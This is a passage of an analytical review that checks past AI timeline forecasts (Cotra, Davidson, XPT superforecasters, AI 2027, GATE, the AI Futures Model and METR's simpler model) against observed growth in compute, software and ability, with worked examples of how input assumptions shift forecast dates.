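| Effective compute | 2.4x | 10.7x (Alexander) or about 12x (Crox) |

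Alexander and Crox get slightly different observed totals because they use different estimates of training compute. They disagree more about what the forecasters had expected. Crox gives about 2.5x a year for Davidson's model, while Alexander says that both Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x. Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.4x, so Crox's figure is more plausible. Alexander also gives 3.6x for the observed growth in training compute, so he may have mixed up the two.

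The spending forecast was further off than "close" suggests, because over five years, growth of 1.4x a year multiplies spending by about 5, while 2.5x multiplies it by nearly 100. In a comparison of Cotra's rates with Alexander's observed rates, software accounts for about 56% of the shortfall in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and training compute for the other 44%. However, Cotra's rates were for 2025 onwards, and most of the data are from before then.

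Cotra did better on prices. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, which is the rate she had assumed. Barnett had argued for 3.5 years. That was about right for 32-bit arithmetic on consumer hardware, where the prices in the first table halved every 3.8 years. But AI developers buy other chips, and Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

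How accurate Cotra's price forecast looks depends on when it is checked. In mid-2024 it would have looked too optimistic, because price-performance had grown only 6% a year since 2023. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on her software estimate than on any other main part of her model. Hernandez and Brown had used AlexNet to measure progress of about 1.7x a year, and she based her estimate mainly on that figure. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could work directly on a benchmark for it, and partly because it might require separate advances in areas such as vision and language.

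That adjustment explains about a third of her error on software. The rest came from her source, which measured progress on a task that had become easy. Alexander argues that software progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the simplest improvements. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had correctly guessed that Cotra's rate was too slow, but he had two more years of data than she did.

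Alexander thinks correcting only the rate of software progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. A rough calculation suggests a smaller effect. Under her rates, effective compute grows by about 10 orders of magnitude between 2025 and her median of 2052. If software improved 3x a year and her other rates stayed the same, that growth would take until about 2039. If effective compute grew 10.7x a year, it would take until about 2035.

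Cotra's lifetime anchor has also been partly tested. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If software had improved 3x a year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the anchor's median. Grok 4 was not transformative AI, which fits the low weight (5%) she gave this anchor.

### How Davidson's date moved to 2030

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's figures replace the old ones. Crox's own steps show that the new figures account for only part of the change.

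| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's figures for compute and software | late 2034 |
| Crox's estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so a system already at 2.5% needs just over five more. This lowered the estimated requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox's headline date of about 2030 also accounts for a fast scenario and a slow one.

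Epoch AI's figures come from data on actual models, but the 2.5% is mostly Crox's judgement. He cited tests in which AI systems did about as well as researchers given four hours. He also calculated that if AI automated even 1% of research tasks, researchers might pay about $500 a month for it, and he guessed that they would pay more. Neither the tests nor the calculation measures what share of research a model can do. For anyone who accepts the measured growth rates but doubts the 2.5%, the better updated date is 2034, not 2030.

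Crox's fast scenario put the start at 10% and had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026. The scenario has almost certainly failed, since none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work in November 2026 met its standard for employees.

### Experts on long-range dates

The earliest known survey of AI experts dates from 1973. According to Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, almost all the British and American computer scientists surveyed expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years. They were right about that, but their estimates split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer, and the 20-year and 50-year dates have both passed.

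Optimism about AI was highest from 1956 to 1973, though Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate it. After that, few experts said human-level AI might come soon, contrary to the belief that they have predicted imminent success ever since.

Forecast dates for human-level AI have tended to move later. From a chart of forecasts collected by Grace, Muehlhauser estimated that the median moved about one year later with each passing year. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in 2012 that over a third of the predictions in their collection put AI 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser also cites them to explain that experts are likely to be poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive because they don't get repeated feedback, unlike weather forecasters, who soon learn how wrong they were.

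Muehlhauser confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. He suggested defining it as a machine that could match a median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, even if it cost 10,000 times as much. His prediction was right, but it was a safe forecast and therefore not very informative.

Probabilities are harder to score. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022. It didn't arrive, but the forecast had given that result a 90% chance, so this single outcome can hardly distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

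### Survey milestones and the 2022 tournament

The AI Impacts surveys also cover tasks that were expected sooner. In 2016 the combined forecast was 2024 for machine translation, 2026 for high-school essays and 2027 for truck driving. Translation arrived roughly on time. Chatbots could write good school essays by about 2023, some three years early, although researchers surveyed that year still expected history essays that would earn high marks to come later. It is too early to judge the truck-driving forecast. Respondents to later surveys gave later dates for most of the 2016 tasks, so essays were an exception to the slower-than-expected progress these researchers saw.

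The XPT tournament also tested forecasts of inputs. Rose Hadshar compared the forecasts, completed in October 2022, with Epoch AI's figures. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million, and the other experts expected $60 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had spent $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, so the superforecasters' figure was probably already too low when they gave it.

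The forecasters were further off on growth in spending. Superforecasters expected spending to rise by 6% to 11% a year, and experts by 6% to 20%. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. That is eight times the estimate for GPT-4, or growth of roughly 130% a year over about two and a half years. Forecasters had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million, that rapid growth couldn't last many more years, and that a shortage of text would keep models small.

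These errors greatly affect AI timelines. In the version of the Direct Approach that Hadshar used, Epoch AI's inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. The superforecasters' figures for spending and software moved the median to 2065, and the experts' figures moved it to 2052.

The software question, about how far the compute needed to match AlexNet would fall, may have been a poor test. Extending the trend gave a 382-fold reduction by the end of 2024, and the median forecaster expected less. But one team noticed that nobody had submitted entries to the page where OpenAI collected new results, and progress that isn't reported there can't be scored.

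The clearest error on benchmarks was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is stronger evidence about the forecasters' accuracy than a 10% event failing to happen, because the superforecasters gave the actual result a probability about 22 times lower than a forecast of 50% would have.

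Some XPT forecasts can be shown to be wrong without waiting for the outcome. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. Experts gave 16% and 10%. An event can't be less likely by the later date, so at least one forecast in each pair is wrong. A small inconsistency can look large when the probabilities are this low, but the experts' gap of six percentage points is hard to dismiss.

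Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review by Carie Mullins, which suggests that quantitative trends usually predict technology better than expert judgement does. The forecasts for spending fit that finding. So does Cotra's adjustment to the AlexNet trend, since the trend was already too slow and she judged that it should be slower. But Moravec could not have used trends in computing power to predict when a household robot would work. The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2030 and beyond will also test judgement, but they can't be scored yet.

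### Dated forecasts for software and data

People who think software matters most have made few precise forecasts. Early AI researchers were an exception. Moravec recounts that experts in the 1950s believed computers needed only the right programs to control robots that would clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two. Those robots hadn't arrived by the 1970s. Moravec blamed weak computers, and if he was right, the forecast failed because it didn't allow for hardware. McCarthy thought the computers were powerful enough but the theory was missing. He attached no date to this view, so nobody can test it as a forecast.

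Scher and Shah made a more exact forecast for software, predicting how little compute a developer would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by the end of September 2026. Scoring this forecast requires a reliable compute estimate for a model that matches DeepSeek's, and many developers no longer publish such figures.

The best-known forecast about data is Epoch AI's 2022 prediction that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI replaced it with a later range. It is too early to judge the newer forecast, which will also be harder to score because developers can use synthetic data and reinforcement learning long before they have used all the available text.

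### Forecasts made for 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey in which 413 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025. The combined forecast, which was the median of the respondents' median answers, was about right on benchmarks, too low on the revenue of AI companies and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The typical respondent also expected machines to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Respondents who expected this by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, so the survey gives little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply for ordinary work. The AI Futures Project suggests that accurate benchmark forecasts mean AI is roughly on track for 2030, though it calls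 this inference naive.

Members of the AI Futures Project did well overall, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, a set of computer security tasks on which AI improved faster than the combined forecast. Vollmer's worst error was overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Larsen and Kokotajlo's was overestimating progress on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering.

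Kokotajlo and Larsen had also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable quantities had advanced at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen in about the middle of 2029.

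That simple adjustment may be too small. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, so slower early progress also delays AI's contribution to later research. But one year is a short test, and benchmark scores often jump when a new model comes out.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Claim | Forecast date | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 1950s: robots do household chores | 1960s or 1970s | Failed | Too little computing power, in Moravec's view |
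| Moravec: hardware to match the brain for $1,000 | 2020s | Reached or nearly reached by 2025, at peak graphics-card speed | No large error |
| Moravec: general household robots | 2010 | Failed | Enough hardware by his estimate, but not the ability |
| Kurzweil: hardware to match the brain for about $2,000 | about 2020 | About 300 times too little computation | Assumed that capacity would double every year |
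| Cotra: effective compute grows 2.4x a year | from 2025 | 10.7x to 12x, mostly on earlier data | Software, spending and longer training runs |
| Crox's fast scenario: AI does all tasks | end of 2026 | Almost certainly failed | Fast assumptions for every input |
| AI Impacts respondents: school essays | 2026 | Reached about 2023 | Underestimated language models |
| XPT superforecasters: training costs grow 6% to 11% a year | 2024–2030 | About 130% a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Expected the trend to slow sharply |
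| XPT superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | end of 2025 | Reached in July 2025 | Underestimated progress in mathematics |
| Epoch AI: high-quality text runs out | before 2026 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Left out filtered web pages and repeated training |
| 2025 survey: revenue of AI companies | end of 2025 | Higher than forecast | Underestimated growth in sales |
| *AI 2027*: measurable progress in 2025 | end of 2025 | About two-thirds of the predicted pace | Expected faster gains, including on benchmarks |

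## How the approaches can be compared and combined

Moravec forecast the price of a computer, Cotra forecast when developers could afford a training run, and respondents to AI Impacts' survey forecast when machines would beat people at every task. Ranking them by the accuracy of their dates would favour whoever chose the event that was easiest to predict. A fair comparison requires forecasts of the same event, under the same conditions and made with the same information.

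Forecasts made at different times are hard to compare because information goes out of date quickly. Within three months in early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each moved their median date for the automation of coding about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of any difference between their newest forecasts and a survey from December 2024 would therefore come from two years of news. Since August 2026, their forecasts have also been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, unlike an ordinary forecast of a date.

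Forecasters also need to state probabilities, because a bare date can't be scored until it passes. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 50% scores 0.25 either way, while someone who gives 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. One event proves little, so a useful comparison covers many smaller milestones.

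A forecast date also combines an estimate of how fast the inputs grow with an estimate of how much they improve AI's abilities. Errors in the two estimates can cancel out, so each estimate needs its own score.

### A worked example

Suppose that human-level AI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's best model, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. If growth rates stay constant, the time to cross it is

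years = gap / (log₁₀ of yearly compute growth + log₁₀ of yearly software growth)

Compute growth of 4.5x a year adds 0.65 orders of magnitude each year. Software adds another 0.48 if it improves 3x a year, or 1 if it improves 10x a year.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Compute alone | With software at 3x | With software at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 6 | 9.2 years | 5.3 years | 3.6 years |
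| 8 | 12.2 years | 7.1 years | 4.8 years |

If software improves 3x a year, widening the gap from 4 to 8 orders of magnitude delays the date by 3.5 years. With a gap of 6, raising software progress from 3x to 10x a year brings the date forward by only 1.7 years, so the gap matters about twice as much within these ranges. Across Ho's whole interval for software, 2x to 50x a year, the date moves by 3.7 years, about as much as when the gap widens from 4 to 8. But the true range for the gap is probably wider too. Davidson allowed one to nine orders of magnitude between AI that does a fifth of all work and AI that does all of it.

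The table also shows why the parts of a forecast need separate scores. A forecaster who expects a gap of 4 and no software progress puts the date 6.1 years away. Another who expects a gap of 8 and software at 10x puts it 4.8 years away. Their dates are only 1.3 years apart, even though they disagree widely about both the gap and software progress.

Now suppose that compute growth halves. On a logarithmic scale, half of 4.5x a year is about 2.1x. Software might carry on as before, or its growth might halve too, if researchers depend on growing compute for experiments and for methods that work best in large models. With a gap of 6, the results are:

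| Software growth before the slowdown | No slowdown | Software unaffected | Software growth halved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 5.3 years | 7.5 years | 10.6 years |
| 10x a year | 3.6 years | 4.5 years | 7.3 years |

In either row, the date changes by about three years depending on whether software depends on compute. That is a larger difference than the choice between 3x and 10x made before the slowdown. A later slowdown delays the date less. If it began after three years, the 3x forecasts would be 6.2 and 7.6 years instead of 7.5 and 10.6.

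### Extending measured ability

A forecaster can avoid most of these questions by directly extending the trend in a measure of AI ability, such as METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That trend already includes the effects of chips, algorithms, data and anything else that has been improving, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how much compute a secretive developer used or estimate how much each factor contributed.

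*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, contains a forecast of this kind. Frontier models had improved by 0.55 units a year, and continuing that line gave a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. To give the number a meaning, the researchers fitted a formula to models that METR had also tested:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The fitted line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. If the score rises by 0.55 units a year, horizons grow 7.6x a year, doubling about every four months. A score of 4.4 corresponds to roughly 1,900 hours, almost a year of full-time work. However, a score only 0.1 units higher lengthens the horizon by nearly half, so small errors in the line make a large difference to the forecast after three years.

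Revenue is another output that can be extrapolated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, and it isn't clear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

A forecaster who ignores the causes of a trend can't tell when it will change. A line fitted while compute grew 4.5x a year gives the same forecast even if compute growth later halves, although the worked example implies that this would cause a delay of one to five years. A temporary boost can also make the line too steep, and Kokotajlo suspects that the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning gave AI such a boost after 2024.

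A forecaster must also decide which score is high enough. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether automating a company's coding would require a horizon of one month or 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take 3.4 years if horizons doubled every four months.

Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR has to build each task and pay skilled people to complete it, and both become more expensive as tasks get longer. In early 2026, its longest tasks took people around 16 hours. A model that succeeds at nearly all of them has a horizon too long for the tasks to measure.

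The METR chart also has statistical problems. According to Kokotajlo, a model that improves at some tasks can get a shorter horizon, because the improvement changes the shape of the curve that METR fits to the model's success rates. METR also seems to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises the chart after fitting new statistical models to the same public data.

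A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of some software tasks that take people years or decades. These tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Even for them, the horizon at 90% reliability would be more like hours or days.

### GATE

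Combined models are meant to represent the causes of AI progress and also forecast a date. Epoch AI's GATE, published in March 2025, links AI progress to the economy that pays for it. In the model, investment in chips, factories and research produces effective compute, which determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

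GATE models the world's investment as the choice of a planner who foresees the future and spends to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the planner can't build unlimited factories at once. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation needs, which usually makes it invest more cautiously, or have it overlook some of the benefits of research.

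In GATE, hardware and software progress both depend on investment, while modellers use judgement mainly to choose settings, such as the compute needed for full automation. The AI Futures Project notes that GATE follows Cotra's method for estimating that compute, and that GATE's median settings give 2034 for AGI.

Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out the supply and quality of data. The model also reduces algorithmic progress to one number, so it can't represent methods that help more at larger scale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE handled the reinvestment of AI revenue in chip factories better than earlier models. But he considered some of its assumptions "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". He could not see how it allowed for AI becoming faster and better at research than people, or for the compute that companies spend on experiments.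 These omissions matter more once AI does most of the research than in the first stages of automation.

### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project published a different kind of model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that does all the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extended METR's trend until it reached the time horizon the forecasters thought such a system would need.

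They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling every 4.5 months. In some simulations the doubling time stayed the same, apart from the effect of AI speeding up research. In about 45%, each doubling also took 10% less time than the one before. Without the effect of AI on research, n doublings then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

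In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value, even if AI can do only a nanosecond of work today. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the full model still gave a median of 2035.

The choice of curve also affects how much the other choices matter. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the times are:

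| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

On the curve with shrinking doubling times, an eightyfold disagreement about the requirement moves the date by only eight months. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, for which titotal found little evidence. To show how weakly the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

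titotal also ran the calculation backwards and found that it implied a much larger speed-up in AI research since 2022 than one of the forecasters believed in. And although the more complex version of the model came with a curve fitted to results on RE-Bench, the simulations used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would master that benchmark.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. Correcting a bug titotal found in how the model handled AI speeding up research moved the median date by nine months. All the corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

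The forecasters kept the assumption that horizons could accelerate, and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do, so the skills for one long task carry over to others.

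This is a reasonable argument that the trend would bend at some point on the way to AI of that kind, but it doesn't show that the bend begins at 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10% less time. The forecasters defended publishing such a model by saying that people must make decisions that depend on AGI dates anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. titotal preferred plans that would still work if every forecast were wrong.

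### The AI Futures Model and its updates

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It first uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The final stage models how AI systems improve themselves.

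The forecasters represent hardware with a projection of the leading company's compute. Software improves through research by people and AI systems, and the supply of experiments limits that research. Software accounts for most of the progress in most simulations. The forecasters do not model data separately because they assume that data improve in step with algorithms. They say that only some of the model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

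With Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, almost five years later than in the comparable version of the AI 2027 model. About two of those years come from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before that point. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiments, and revised settings add about a year each. The forecasters said these improvements to the model had changed their views more than any new evidence about AI had.

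The shape of the horizon curve still matters. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a constant doubling time delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but a doubling time of four months brings it back to 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing this curve's setting alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

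The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the results. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. In a note for the AI Futures Project, he also described part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo as a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents will lead to full automation.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the compute requirement, from revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x, so the time needed is

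log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

which leads to mid-2028. Requiring 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months, so the definition of success matters much less than it does with time horizons. But if current uplift is really 1.2x, the top of the range that METR found in one study, the date moves back by about a year. Much of the evidence for faster uplift comes from surveys of Anthropic's own staff.

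Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the settings for all three methods, which also rely on the same projections of compute and research. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

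The forecasts changed again in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

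This is a large change to base mainly on one uncertain estimate for one company. The forecasters calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found by July that measurable progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Both could be true if the acceleration is very recent. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

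### A simpler combined model

Kwa built his own model partly because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. His has eight, and its main equation is

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

where A is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks. If AI does half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it does 99%, each gets 100 times as much. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

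The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa was unsure how steep the curve is, and his range implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. His median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032, in a model with no accelerating horizons and no AI that ever does the whole job. The two settings that affected this date most were β and the steepness of the curve, which determines the same kind of gap as in the worked example.

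| | GATE | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Grows with investment | Projection for the leading company | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| Software | Grows with research spending | People and AI do research, limited by experiments | Grows with labour and compute |
| From compute to ability | Assumed requirement for full automation | Horizons, uplift or revenue | S-shaped curve |
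| Main guesses | Compute requirement, how well AI replaces people | Shape of the horizon curve, current uplift, research taste | Steepness of the curve, how fast ideas get harder |
| Central date | 2034 for AGI | 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher | 2032 for 99% of AI research |

The dates in the last row refer to different events, and the forecasters made them at different times, so they are not a ranking. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model and called its settings educated guesses. He also thought the model probably couldn't be tested against past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. The same problem affects every model whose results depend mainly on automated research.

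### Observations that would separate the approaches

As long as compute, software and research staff keep growing at their usual rates, most of these methods forecast similar progress for the next year or two. Their forecasts differ more when the growth rate of one input changes, so forecasters can write down in advance what they expect to see if that happens.

A slowdown in compute would be the most useful test of these approaches. The AI Futures Project puts recent growth in the ECI at about 15 points a year. If compute growth halved, extending this trend would still give 15 points a year, while the worked example gives 11 or 12 if software is unaffected. Whitfill and colleagues expect progress to slow in proportion to compute, which would mean about 7.5. The leading models are often only a few points apart, so it could take two years to tell 7.5 from 11. Analysts would also need to know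 that compute for experiments had slowed as well as compute for training.

If AI speeds up research, the opposite pattern should appear, with ability rising faster while compute grows at its usual rate. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the pace lasts, the company's models should gain ECI points about twice as fast as before. A company could also achieve this gain by buying more chips, so its compute records would also help identify the cause.

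Plotting time horizons against the ECI would test the disagreement about whether horizons are accelerating. The AI Futures Project expects the ECI to rise steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute, but expects horizons to grow faster and faster. If so, horizons should curve upwards against the ECI on a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line. The test doesn't depend on how fast compute or software is growing, but it needs reliable measurements of very long horizons.

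Differences in AI's performance between tasks can help show how much data matters. AI does better at work that is easy to score than at other work. If compute and better algorithms raise ability in general, this gap should shrink as models improve, even for tasks where companies have bought little new data, whereas it should last if data matter most.

Survey organisers could include expert opinion in these comparisons by asking conditional questions. They could ask half the respondents when they expect human-level AI, and the other half when they would expect it if compute growth halved from 2028. Researchers who think progress depends mainly on new ideas should give nearly the same dates in both groups.
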